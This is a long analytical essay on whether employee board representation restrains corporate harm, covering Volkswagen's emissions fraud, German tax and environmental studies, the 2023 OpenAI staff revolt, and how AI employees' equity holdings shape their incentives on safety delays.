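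All four denied Piëch's claims. Osterloh and Huber said in a joint statement, reported by Fortune (2017), that a warning might have allowed them to spare the company and its workforce substantial harm. Volkswagen said its own investigation had found no evidence for the claims, according to Space Daily's *Dieselgate fallout leads to score settling at Volkswagen*. Fox News' *VW denies reports board members got early warning of scandal* reports that Winterkorn has said he learned of the problem only shortly before American investigators announced it in September 2015.

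If Piëch was telling the truth, two leading staff directors kept quiet for some months. But the warning came after about eight years of cheating, so their silence would not explain why the board failed to discover it earlier.

Some Volkswagen employees knew about the emissions-cheating device long before an outside research team exposed it. Systemic Justice Project's *Lie of Emission* traces the device to a meeting of a small group at the Wolfsburg headquarters in 2006. Volkswagen's American chief executive told Congress that the device was not a corporate decision. Gelter thinks a relatively large number of employees must have known about it. The case counts against the argument that worker directors bring the workforce's knowledge into the boardroom, because engineers who were breaking the law had no reason to tell the works council.

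### Was codetermination to blame?

Elson and colleagues think codetermination made the board a weaker monitor. Worker directors sit on the board that supervises their own managers. On many German boards, the shareholders' directors respond by dealing with managers informally, holding fewer board meetings or having papers sent out only shortly before them, which leaves the whole board badly informed. At Volkswagen, the controlling family, the state and the workforce all wanted growth, so none of them had much reason to ask how the company was achieving it.

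The argument about growth fits the facts better than the argument about supervision. Weak supervision lets employees do less work, but Volkswagen's engineers were working hard to help the company sell cars. Elson and colleagues do not blame codetermination alone. They think the family's control and the state's shareholding also contributed, and both would have remained even if Volkswagen had removed every staff director.

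In *Did the German stakeholder model fail in Wirecard and Volkswagen*, Langenbucher blames Volkswagen's emissions fraud on expansion at all costs, a hierarchical culture and a small group of powerful shareholders. She compares it to American scandals such as Enron and Theranos. Companies can commit this kind of fraud without codetermination. Wirecard, a German payments company that faked much of its accounts, had avoided codetermination, and its shareholders had chosen every director. Cummins, an American engine maker with no worker representatives on its board, agreed in 2023 to pay more than $1.6 billion to settle claims that it, like Volkswagen, had fitted vehicles with defeat devices.

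But Langenbucher accepts that executives, the family, the state and the staff directors probably formed an informal coalition. She also mentions research suggesting that some managers commit fraud partly out of a sense of duty to "their" employees. That would make a loyal workforce part of the motive, even if no staff director knew about the fraud.

Bodie (2019), in *Worker Participation, Sustainability, and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Elson and colleagues. He also criticises the cosy relationship between managers and labour leaders, but he would give employees more power at every level of the company. A junior engineer with real protection might have refused to install the device. This is plausible, but we can't confirm it from Volkswagen's experience, because management below the board was still top-down.

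In this scandal, employees held half the board seats, had a powerful works council and could count on a friendly state government, yet they still failed to stop their company from polluting the air. One scandal cannot show whether codetermination makes fraud more or less likely.

### Taxes and accounts

Tax avoidance also harms outsiders, because other taxpayers have to make up the money or accept worse public services. Accounting researchers used the 500-employee threshold for one-third codetermination to test whether staff directors restrain tax avoidance. They studied 203 listed companies with fewer than 1,000 employees in Germany between 2009 and 2015. They classed a company as aggressive in its tax planning if it reported a lower tax rate than companies of similar size in its industry.

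On average, companies with staff directors avoided tax as aggressively as companies without them. But staff directors were associated with less avoidance among the companies that avoided the most tax, and with more avoidance among those that avoided the least.

From a shareholder's point of view, more tax avoidance by cautious companies is good monitoring, since paying more tax than necessary wastes money, but other taxpayers lose out. The researchers then grouped companies by their foreign sales, a rough measure of how easily they could move jobs abroad, and by whether they were short of money.

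| Company | Association with staff directors where tax planning was most aggressive | Association where it was least aggressive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low foreign sales | Less avoidance | More avoidance |
| High foreign sales | Less avoidance | No clear change |
| Short of money, low foreign sales | No clear change | More avoidance |
| Short of money, high foreign sales | No clear change | No clear change |

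Staff directors' influence on tax planning closely followed employees' interests. Where tax planning could send jobs abroad, they did not encourage more of it. Where the company was short of money, they no longer restrained the worst offenders, presumably because the tax savings helped keep the company in business. They protected other taxpayers most when doing so did little harm to employees.

The same researchers looked at ways companies make profits appear higher, such as producing more goods than they can sell. A factory that has fixed costs of $1 million and makes and sells 10,000 units counts the whole $1 million against this year's sales. If it makes 20,000 units and still sells 10,000, accounting rules let it assign half the cost to the unsold stock, so this year's profit looks $500,000 higher. This may mislead investors, but it gives employees more work. Companies with staff directors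 produced more than others, even among those already producing the most. Among companies that cut administrative spending hardest to improve their results, those with staff directors cut less.

Staff directors did better where their colleagues' pay was not involved. Companies with staff directors were less likely to use extreme accounting estimates to raise or lower their reported profits. Langenbucher also notes that codetermined companies tend to do better on disclosure and accounting, but that it is hard to prove codetermination is the reason.

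The tax study has the same difficulty. Companies on the two sides of the threshold were similar in size but differed in profitability. When the researchers tried false thresholds between 600 and 1,400 employees, they mostly found no effect, which makes it less likely that size explains the results. They still advise interpreting the findings with caution.

Who elects the staff directors probably matters too. Because only employees in Germany could vote, staff directors had a reason to keep jobs there. In *Codetermination's Moment of Truth*, Dammann (2024) asks whether American companies with staff directors should let their overseas employees vote. He thinks there is no simple answer, since this would increase both the benefits and the drawbacks of codetermination. It would give some people abroad a vote, but only if they already worked for the company.

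### Environmental policies and actual pollution

Studies of environmental policy are more favourable to staff directors. Scholz and Vitols (2019) scored German companies on the strength of their codetermination and found that those with higher scores were more likely to adopt what the researchers call substantive social responsibility policies, such as targets for reducing pollution. These companies were no more likely to adopt symbolic policies, such as joining the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge of good conduct.

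A target is more useful than a pledge because outsiders can check whether the company meets it. But Scholz and Vitols measured only whether companies had targets, and a company can set one and then miss it or cheat. In September 2015, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index ranked Volkswagen the world's most sustainable carmaker shortly before regulators exposed its emissions cheating. The comparison also shows only a correlation.

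A study of executives' pay in France gives a stronger test of cause and effect. Since 2013, France has required its largest companies to have staff directors. *Board-level employee representation and corporate sustainability* (Cavaco, Crifo and Reberioux, 2025) compared changes at companies that gained staff directors with changes over the same period at companies that did not. Staff directors made companies significantly more likely to tie executives' pay to social responsibility goals, especially if they sat on the committee that sets pay. In a separate analysis, the researchers found that tying pay to these goals improved companies' social responsibility performance.

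Tying executives' pay to a social responsibility goal is better evidence than a written policy, since an executive who misses the goal loses money. But social responsibility is broad, and a company could score well by training its staff and reducing workplace accidents, which employees want anyway, without doing anything for its neighbours.

Research from Australia suggests that what employees are asked to do makes a difference. Raymond Markey and colleagues found that workplaces with more employee participation made more effort to reduce their carbon emissions (summarised in Böckler Impuls, 2019). The effort was greatest where several kinds of participation were combined, and where joint committees of managers and employees had an explicit mandate to deal with the environment. Participation ranged from team discussions to elected representatives, so the study was not specifically about board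 seats. It also measured only effort, and none of these studies measured how much pollution codetermination prevented.

German staff directors have no mandate to protect people outside the company. They must put the company's interest first, and *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany* (Sadowski, 2021) explains that this means its long-term earning power and competitiveness. A staff director who opposed a profitable but harmful plan would therefore have to argue that it was bad for the company. Sadowski also cites a survey in which 97% of employee representatives on supervisory boards also sat on works councils. They spend much of their time on jobs and working conditions and probably bring those priorities to the board.

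### Coal jobs and mine safety

The same kind of worker can protect people well against one danger and poorly against another, as in the case of coal. Burning coal warms the climate, and most of the people it harms live far from any German mine. When Germany considered phasing out coal power, the miners' union, IG BCE, opposed a quick phase-out. In October 2018, it brought thousands of miners and power station workers to a demonstration in the Rhineland.

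The union eventually accepted an end to coal power. Its leader sat on the government commission that proposed in January 2019 to end it by 2038 at the latest. The plan included up to €40 billion for the mining regions and payments to support older employees until they retired. Parliament passed the exit into law in 2020. Employees whose jobs depended on the harm were willing to give it up once someone else agreed to pay and they had nearly 20 years to adjust, but a slower exit meant more carbon dioxide. The case is limited evidence about staff directors themselves, because the government and the union settled the main terms outside the companies' boardrooms.

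Underground miners have strong reasons to want caution. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Alison Morantz compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. Union mines had 14% to 32% fewer traumatic injuries and 29% to 83% fewer deaths. They also had more reported minor injuries, probably because union miners were more willing to report them. Union mines may have differed in other ways, but the gap in deaths is large and hard to explain by underreporting.

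A union that spends money to prevent roof collapses is protecting the lives of the workers who voted for it, and it needs no special concern for strangers to do so. Something similar probably holds at a chemical plant, where a leak reaches the workers before the town. If staff directors there insisted on better valves, the neighbours would benefit too.

### Three decisions at an AI developer

Employees' interests match outsiders' when the same event would hurt both, when the company is likely to be caught and punished, or when caution protects jobs. Their interests conflict when the harm happens far from employees and they would lose money or jobs by preventing it. AI developers make decisions of both kinds.

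Security funding is the most promising area for worker directors to protect the public. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could use the model against the public. The theft would also hurt everyone who works at the company, because the weights are its most valuable property. Security teams provide jobs too, and the German evidence on administrative spending suggests that worker directors might resist cutting them. Worker directors might be less keen on security rules that locked researchers out of parts of the system and slowed their work.

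Delaying a release looks more like the Volkswagen case. Suppose testers find that a new model can help criminals break into hospital networks, and that fixing it will take three months. The delay would benefit the hospitals, but the company would lose three months' sales and perhaps its lead over a rival. Employees have a selfish reason to wait if people would quickly trace an attack back to the model, but if nobody could trace it, they would have to act from conscience. A law that made developers report such attacks and pay for the damage would increase both *p* and *L* in the earlier formula, giving staff directors more reason to vote for the delay. Gelter similarly thinks that good behaviour by companies in general depends less on who elects the directors than on how well the legal compliance system works.

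Halting a training run only partly resembles closing an unsafe mine. If the run might produce a system that could kill large numbers of people, the researchers, like miners, would be in danger themselves, along with everyone else. But closing an unsafe tunnel protects the miners from it, while a researcher who stops her own company's run is still in danger if a rival carries on. She may also think the risk is tiny, or trust her own team more than the rival's. Stopping, meanwhile, is certain to hurt her colleagues, some of whom may have spent a year preparing the run.

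The coal exit suggests that an AI developer could make a safety pause easier for staff to accept by promising in advance that nobody would lose pay or a job because of it. But employees who own shares could still lose far more than their salaries in share value.

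## What did OpenAI's staff do in November 2023, and why?

The staff revolt at OpenAI returned Sam Altman to his job within five days. It is the nearest thing to a staff vote on who should run an AI developer, although the employees expressed their choice by threatening to resign, and the board had told them very little.

Much of the evidence about their motives is more recent. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI in 2018, sued the company, and in October 2025 his lawyers questioned Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, under oath. More witnesses testified at a trial in spring 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whose account of the firing is right.

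### From the dismissal to the settlement

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the company's president, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. According to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026), on Thursday 16 November Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

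The directors told Altman around noon on Friday that he was fired, and announced it soon afterwards. Their statement accused him of not being "consistently candid in his communications" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that evening. Three senior researchers then quit too.

On Saturday night most employees, including Murati, publicly supported Altman and Brockman, many by posting a heart on social media. Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. Murati had been trying to rehire him, and the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group.

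The staff letter began circulating on Monday 20 November. Tech Monitor reported 505 signatures, and Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported about 600 in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. The count had passed 700 by early evening in New York, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other final counts range from 745 to just over 750.

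Sutskever was one of the signatories. He wrote that morning that he "deeply regrets" his part in the firing (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The other three directors did not agree to reinstate Altman until late on Tuesday.

### What the letter demanded

The signatories accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, which had assured them that it had a job for everyone, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. So signing did not commit anyone to leaving. Mobile World Live reported that the letter also proposed two independent directors: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on the board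 before.

| Staff's demand | Result in November 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| The whole board resigns | Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board; D'Angelo stayed |
| Altman and Brockman return | Both returned to the company, but not to the board |
| Taylor and Hurd become directors | Taylor became chair; the other new seat went to the economist Lawrence Summers |

Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct. It concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

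When their bargaining power was greatest, OpenAI's staff used it to choose which outsiders would oversee the company. They did not ask for a board seat of their own, and they accepted a board on which no one represented them.

The staff also had Microsoft's help. Without its offer of jobs, 700 people would have been threatening to look for work in the same week, and the directors might have doubted that they would do it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for OpenAI. *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that they vetoed at least two, though Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

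Ordinary employees did not produce the letter alone, either. Murati was the first to sign it. Field describes text messages in which Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the board the letter, and she replied that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. Fortune (2023) reported, without naming a source, its reporter's understanding that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

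### The share sale

When the board fired Altman, OpenAI's staff were about to sell shares in a tender offer, which lets employees of a private company sell to investors at a set price. The price valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The Information reported that investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion would be about $1.3 million each. The real amounts must have varied widely, and some of the money would have gone to former employees and other investors.

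The sale was due to close as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part had told The Information that they expected it to collapse or go ahead at a lower price. That night it looked safe again because staff were working to bring Altman back. Anyone hoping to sell could see that the money probably depended on his return, and after he was reinstated the sale was set to go ahead again.

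Some employees later said that money had mattered. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. One thought Altman was not the best chief executive, but millions of dollars were at stake. A typical package included a salary of at least $300,000 and $2 million in equity over four years. Microsoft had only verbally promised to match people's pay, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity they would lose.

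A former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff, which fits the financial motive. Someone with $2 million in OpenAI shares would do best if Altman returned and the shares kept their value. She might lose most of that money by moving to Microsoft, but she might also lose it by staying at OpenAI after everyone else had left. She would therefore have had good reason to sign the letter even if she didn't intend to move.

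We know from these interviews that some people signed for the money, but not how many, because the reporter spoke to a handful of anonymous employees after their side had won.

### Fear that the company would collapse

Employees may also have wanted to save OpenAI for reasons unrelated to their shares. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, and said he signed because he did not want the company destroyed.

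Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI on the risks of very powerful AI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers called her as a witness because she thought the company had drifted from its mission, but she had also signed the letter. She told the jury that she had expected her colleagues to end up at Microsoft if Altman did not return, and that she thought Microsoft would care less about safety than OpenAI did. She may remember her motives as better than they were, but her reasoning was sound if she was right about Microsoft. An employee could therefore demand Altman's return because she wanted more caution.

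The directors made this fear worse. When executives told them that losing Altman would destroy OpenAI and that this would be contrary to its mission, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange in his deposition and said he had disagreed. Toner's answer was defensible for a charity that existed to benefit humanity, since a charity can sometimes serve its purpose best by closing a business. But the letter repeated her answer to employees whose jobs were at stake and who had not heard what Altman had done to justify such an outcome.

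The employees' fear that OpenAI would collapse also made a collapse more likely. Nadella worried that the staff would leave in large numbers, according to Courthouse News, and hired Altman partly to keep him from starting a new company or joining a competitor. Salesforce and others also began trying to recruit the staff. Each new signature on the employees' letter made it more likely that OpenAI would be left with almost no staff if the board stood firm, which gave the remaining employees a stronger reason to sign. By Monday evening their fear was justified, largely because of the letter.

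### Loyalty to Altman

The hearts suggest that many employees liked Altman or at least wanted to be seen supporting him. He said in an interview that he approved every hire at OpenAI, so most employees owed their jobs partly to him. He had also led the company through the success of ChatGPT, and some of them probably thought nobody else could repeat that success.

Signing the letter was poor evidence of loyalty, though. Murati, the first person on the list, had sent Altman a list of complaints about his management in September 2022, including "constant panic" over projects and goals. She later gave Sutskever many of the screenshots he used to persuade the board. In recorded testimony played at the trial, she said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Other signatories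 may also have had serious doubts about him.

Some staff later turned against Altman. In 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about the contracts that stopped departing staff from criticising the company. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a rival, and twelve people are a tiny fraction of those who have worked at OpenAI. Still, his declaration suggests that at least some employees judged Altman more harshly once they had a specific complaint.

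### The board's silence about its reasons

Sutskever had given the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other, but employees saw none of it. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, noted at the time that the board had not explained itself even inside the company. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either, though he had far more leverage over the directors than an engineer did.

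The charge against Altman was hard to explain briefly. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that the cause was a "pattern of behavior" rather than any single act. McCauley said the directors had real doubts that they could trust what Altman told them. Directors who have caught a chief executive in many small deceptions may be right to fire him, but they will struggle to persuade 770 people of that over a weekend, especially if they want to protect the executives who complained.

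Murati could have helped. Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and seemed uninterested in telling her team that she had influenced that decision. Toner thought Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner has an interest in blaming someone else for the board's failure, but the texts and the letter show that Murati was working for Altman's return within days of his firing.

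McCauley testified that she and other directors received reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. He attributed the rushed process to the board's inexperience.

The board's silence probably explains much of the anger, but an explanation might not have prevented the revolt. Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, and both signed the staff letter. The rest of the staff might have reacted differently if they had read the memo, or they might still have wanted the company restored to what it had been.

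### Pressure from colleagues

Some employees told Business Insider they had felt pressure to sign. Toner said in 2024 that many staff feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The letter listed signers by name, and senior managers were among the first to sign, so a researcher who declined could expect her boss to notice.

As the number of signers rose from 505 to 747 of the 770 employees, the number who had not signed fell from 265 to 23, and the pressure on them must have grown. By then it was fairly clear that Altman might return, and the missing names would amount to a short list of people who had not wanted him back. Some late signers had presumably just been asleep or travelling, so the speed of the increase does not measure how many people felt coerced.

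A secret ballot would have removed most of this pressure. Altman would probably still have won, since so many employees backed him publicly before the letter existed. But his support might have been 75% or 85%, and the board might have held out longer if a large minority had voted against him.

The explanations overlap too much to rank with confidence. An engineer could admire Altman, worry about her shares, resent the board's silence and feel watched by her manager, all at the same time. The threat to the company seems to have united staff the most, because it gave those who cared about money and those who cared about safety the same reason to sign.

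### Who did not sign?

Only about 23 people did not sign the letter, and no full list of them is public. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* names four who appear not to have signed. All four were known for their concern about AI safety, and all had left OpenAI by mid-May 2024.

- Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to keep very powerful AI under human control. OpenAI reportedly fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information.
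- Cullen O'Keefe, a policy researcher, left in April.
- Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also left in April. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly when it came close to building human-level AI.
- Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Some employees who declined to sign the letter still wanted the directors to leave. Leike publicly called on them to resign. Aschenbrenner later said that he also thought they should go, but objected that the letter did not require the new board to be independent. The letter did ask for two independent directors. He, too, mentioned pressure to sign.

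The evidence is too thin to conclude that OpenAI punished the people who did not sign the letter. What happened to the other 19 or so is unknown, and Transformer chose these four because they worked on safety. Safety staff were leaving whether or not they had signed. Sutskever resigned in May 2024, and Campbell left at the end of the year, after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team.

Whatever the cause, the departures changed who would vote in a later staff election. If OpenAI had held one in late 2024, several of the people most likely to run on a platform of caution would already have left.

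### Would staff have supported the board over a specific danger?

Nobody gave employees evidence that a particular model was dangerous, so their revolt does not show how they would respond to such evidence. Shear even denied that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety.

The directors did have one specific safety complaint. Sutskever's memo alleged that Altman had misrepresented whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before the company's safety review board, and Altman's critics repeated the charge at the trial. But Sutskever had heard it from Murati, and he admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. If the directors had announced this as their reason, the people who had worked on the model could have confirmed it if it was right, but the revolt would have been even harder to resist if employees had found it to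 be wrong.

If the board had kept Altman and ordered a three-month delay to a model that had failed a safety test, several of the motives behind the letter would have been much weaker. Employees would have known the reason for the decision and had no cause to think the company was about to collapse, and people like Campbell would probably have sided with the board. If the staff had voted in secret, pressure from colleagues would also have mattered less.

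Loyalty to Altman would still have influenced staff if he had opposed the delay. Money would also have mattered, though a three-month delay would ordinarily cost employees much less than losing the whole share sale. The letter is therefore a poor guide to how staff would vote on a delay, but a better one to how they would respond to a decision that threatened the company's survival, such as halting all training for two years.

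### A staff director on the 2023 board

An elected staff director could have affected the outcome by voting, warning the board or informing the staff. Her vote would have mattered only on some versions of the board. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove another director in writing, without a meeting or notice. If dismissing Altman as chief executive required the same majority, refusing to sign would have had the same effect as voting against it. The table assumes that every staff director refused to sign.

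| Board | Signatures needed | Signatures available | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The actual board of six | 4 | 4 | Altman is dismissed |
| One staff director added | 4 of 7 | 4 | Altman is dismissed |
| Two staff directors added | 5 of 8 | 4 | Altman stays |
| Three staff directors added | 5 of 9 | 4 | Altman stays |
| One staff director replaces an outsider | 4 of 6 | 3 | Altman stays |

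Directors elected by staff might also have voted to dismiss the chief executive, because they would have read the memo before deciding. The closest example is Sutskever, an unelected employee with a valuable equity stake, who voted for the dismissal. He reversed himself three days later, when the company seemed about to collapse. An elected director would have had the same fear and would also have had to answer to hundreds of angry voters.

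The other directors might never have shown the memo to a director elected by staff. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of their discussions. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The staff admired Altman, so Sutskever would probably have seen a director they elected as friendly with him. The outside directors would then have had to leave that director out, as they did Brockman, or wait for a different board.

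If they had trusted her, she could have warned them how the staff would react. Sutskever misjudged this even though he worked at the company, but someone who had campaigned for colleagues' votes should have had a better idea. She might have advised the board to wait until employees had sold their shares in December. That would have weakened one motive for the revolt, but also given Altman another month to discover the plan and win over a director.

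A staff director could also have tested the evidence. Sutskever's memo suggested people for the board to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had spoken to them, and he had not approached several of the employees it named. She could have asked them what they had seen, though this might have alerted Altman. Their answers might have given the board a case strong enough to publish or a reason to drop it.

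After the firing, employees might have been more willing to believe a director they had elected than three outsiders they hardly knew. She could not have revealed the board's discussions on her own authority, but the board could have let her say that she had read the evidence and found it convincing. Murati had the standing to say this and chose not to. A staff director would have had less to lose than Murati, whom Altman might soon be managing again, but she would still have had to tell the employees who elected her that they might have to give up the share sale.

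Under Germany's rules for dismissing executives, one staff director who opposed the dismissal could also have delayed it. The four votes against Altman would have met the two-thirds requirement on a board of six, but adding a staff director would have made it a board of seven, where four votes fall short. The question would then have gone to a committee for up to a month. Altman could have used those weeks to organise his supporters, but the directors would have had to explain themselves before anyone lost a job.

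A staff director would probably have been most useful a year earlier, before ChatGPT's release. Toner testified that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was used to the board not being well informed. Employees had built ChatGPT and prepared its launch, so a staff director could have told the other directors about it beforehand, while they could still ask how it had been tested.

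## How do employees' shares affect their view of risk?

When OpenAI's staff revolted in 2023, they stood to lose a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. By late 2026 far more money was at stake, and Anthropic's staff could sell their shares on the stock market. How much a safety delay would cost these employees depends on what they hold and when they can sell it.

### How staff earn shares and sell them

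AI staff usually receive part of their pay as options or restricted stock units. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share that the employee does not have to pay for. Both normally vest over about four years, meaning the employee earns them gradually by staying. Someone who leaves after two years keeps what has vested and loses the rest, so a researcher who fears dismissal for opposing a release could lose her unvested shares as well as her salary.

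Stock options reward employees for risk in the same way they reward chief executives. If a recruit has an option to buy a share at its current price of $83, and that price is equally likely to rise or fall by half, she makes either $41.50 or nothing. A colleague with a restricted stock unit would either gain or lose $41.50, and so would gain nothing on average from the same gamble.

This asymmetry almost disappears once the share price is far above the option's exercise price. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports that options Anthropic granted through 2023 cost an average of 52 cents to exercise. At $83 a share, each is worth $82.48, and a 20% fall in the share price would reduce that by 20.1%. Early employees, who hold the largest fortunes, therefore have little reason to gamble, and they could lose a great deal from a delay.

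Until a company lists, staff can sell mainly through tender offers.

| Date | Company | Staff and former staff sold | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | Valued the company at $500 billion |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to $4.66 billion, including sales by some other shareholders | $25.91 a share |
| Reported in August 2026 | OpenAI | About $7 billion | Valued the company at $852 billion |

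The OpenAI figures come from *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese financial site 金融界, which cites unnamed sources for the latest sale. In that sale, OpenAI bought the shares itself instead of inviting outside investors. The Anthropic figures come from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*.

Anthropic's investors had reportedly wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock in the April sale. 金融界 suggests that staff sold less because some expected a better price after the listing, and the listing price was indeed 3.2 times higher. But the employees most confident in the company's growth probably kept the most shares, so they now have the most to lose if that growth slows.

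### What staff own at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's employees held options and restricted stock units on about 2.8 billion shares when it listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that, at the $83 listing price, these awards were worth an average of about $43.9 million for each of the 5,300 employees. That figure is before tax and about $5.2 billion in total exercise costs, and it excludes shares that staff already owned outright. The awards amount to between 15% and 16% of the company's $1.5 trillion valuation.

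Holdings vary widely around the average. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 600 Anthropic employees hold more than $100 million each and as many as 2,800 hold more than $10 million. A rival firm, Sacra, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees hold at least $1 million, although it counts only vested shares and assumes a lower valuation. IBTimes Australia points out that both figures come from models. If Hill is right, the median voter in a staff election would own about $10 million of stock.

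Much of this wealth still depends on keeping a job. At the end of September, about $73 billion of the $119 billion in gains on Anthropic's options had vested, and EconoTimes reports that none of the restricted stock units it counted had met their service condition by the listing. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four-fifths of its present staff have joined since. Most eligible voters would therefore still have a large part of their shares to earn.

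OpenAI discloses less. When it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, it said its nonprofit owned about 26% and Microsoft about 27%. Other investors and current and former staff together held the remaining 47%. Fundraising has since diluted those stakes. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay that year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The value of a Google DeepMind researcher's shares depends less on any one model, because Alphabet's share price also depends on advertising and cloud computing.

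### When can they sell?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock that day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most will have to set the number of shares, price and date of each sale in advance. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they can make these plans only in a five-day window around quarterly results, and that many must then wait 60 days before selling.

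The founders have to wait longer. According to Financial Express's *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, they can sell up to 29% of their shares from about mid-2027 and the rest from November 2027 at the latest.

Such rules are meant to prevent insider trading, but they could also help a staff vote on safety. Companies usually impose pre-set trading plans only on senior managers. According to Mint, an adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that extending them to all employees would let executives share sensitive information more freely. Staff who cannot sell on bad news can safely be told more of it, perhaps including the results of a model's safety tests.

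But the rules also give staff a reason to care about timing. An employee waiting to sell 35% of her stock in early 2027 would much prefer that a delay be announced after her sale.

OpenAI is not yet listed, and its staff can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges it, so they have reason to oppose anything that might spoil the next tender offer. The company confidentially submitted a draft filing for a listing in June 2026 and has reportedly discussed a private fundraising that would value it at more than $1.2 trillion, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Asked in November whether OpenAI would be ready to list in 2027, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I think so" (The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026)). OpenAI has not published any rules on how staff could sell after a listing.

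### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. An engineer holds $5 million of stock in an AI developer worth $1 trillion. The company is deciding whether to delay a model by six months, which would cut its share price by 20% and cost her $1 million. The delay would also lower the chance of a disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The disaster would kill a random tenth of the world's population.

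The employee's own chance of dying falls by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. If she values her life at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use, the extra safety is worth $1,000 to her, while her private loss is $1 million.

In general, a delay benefits her overall only if Δ*p* × *q* × *V* is greater than *d* × *H*. Here Δ*p* is the fall in the chance of disaster, *q* is her chance of dying if it happens, *V* is the value she puts on her life, *d* is the fall in the share price and *H* is the value of her holding. The disaster would presumably destroy her shares too, but including that loss adds only about $4,000 to the benefit of the delay.

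The delay saves 800,000 lives on average among the world's 8 billion people. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $8 trillion, while the company's shareholders lose $200 billion in total. Even at $1 million each, the lives are worth four times the shareholders' loss. The public would also wait six months longer for whatever good the model does, but those benefits would have to be enormous for the delay to do more harm than good.

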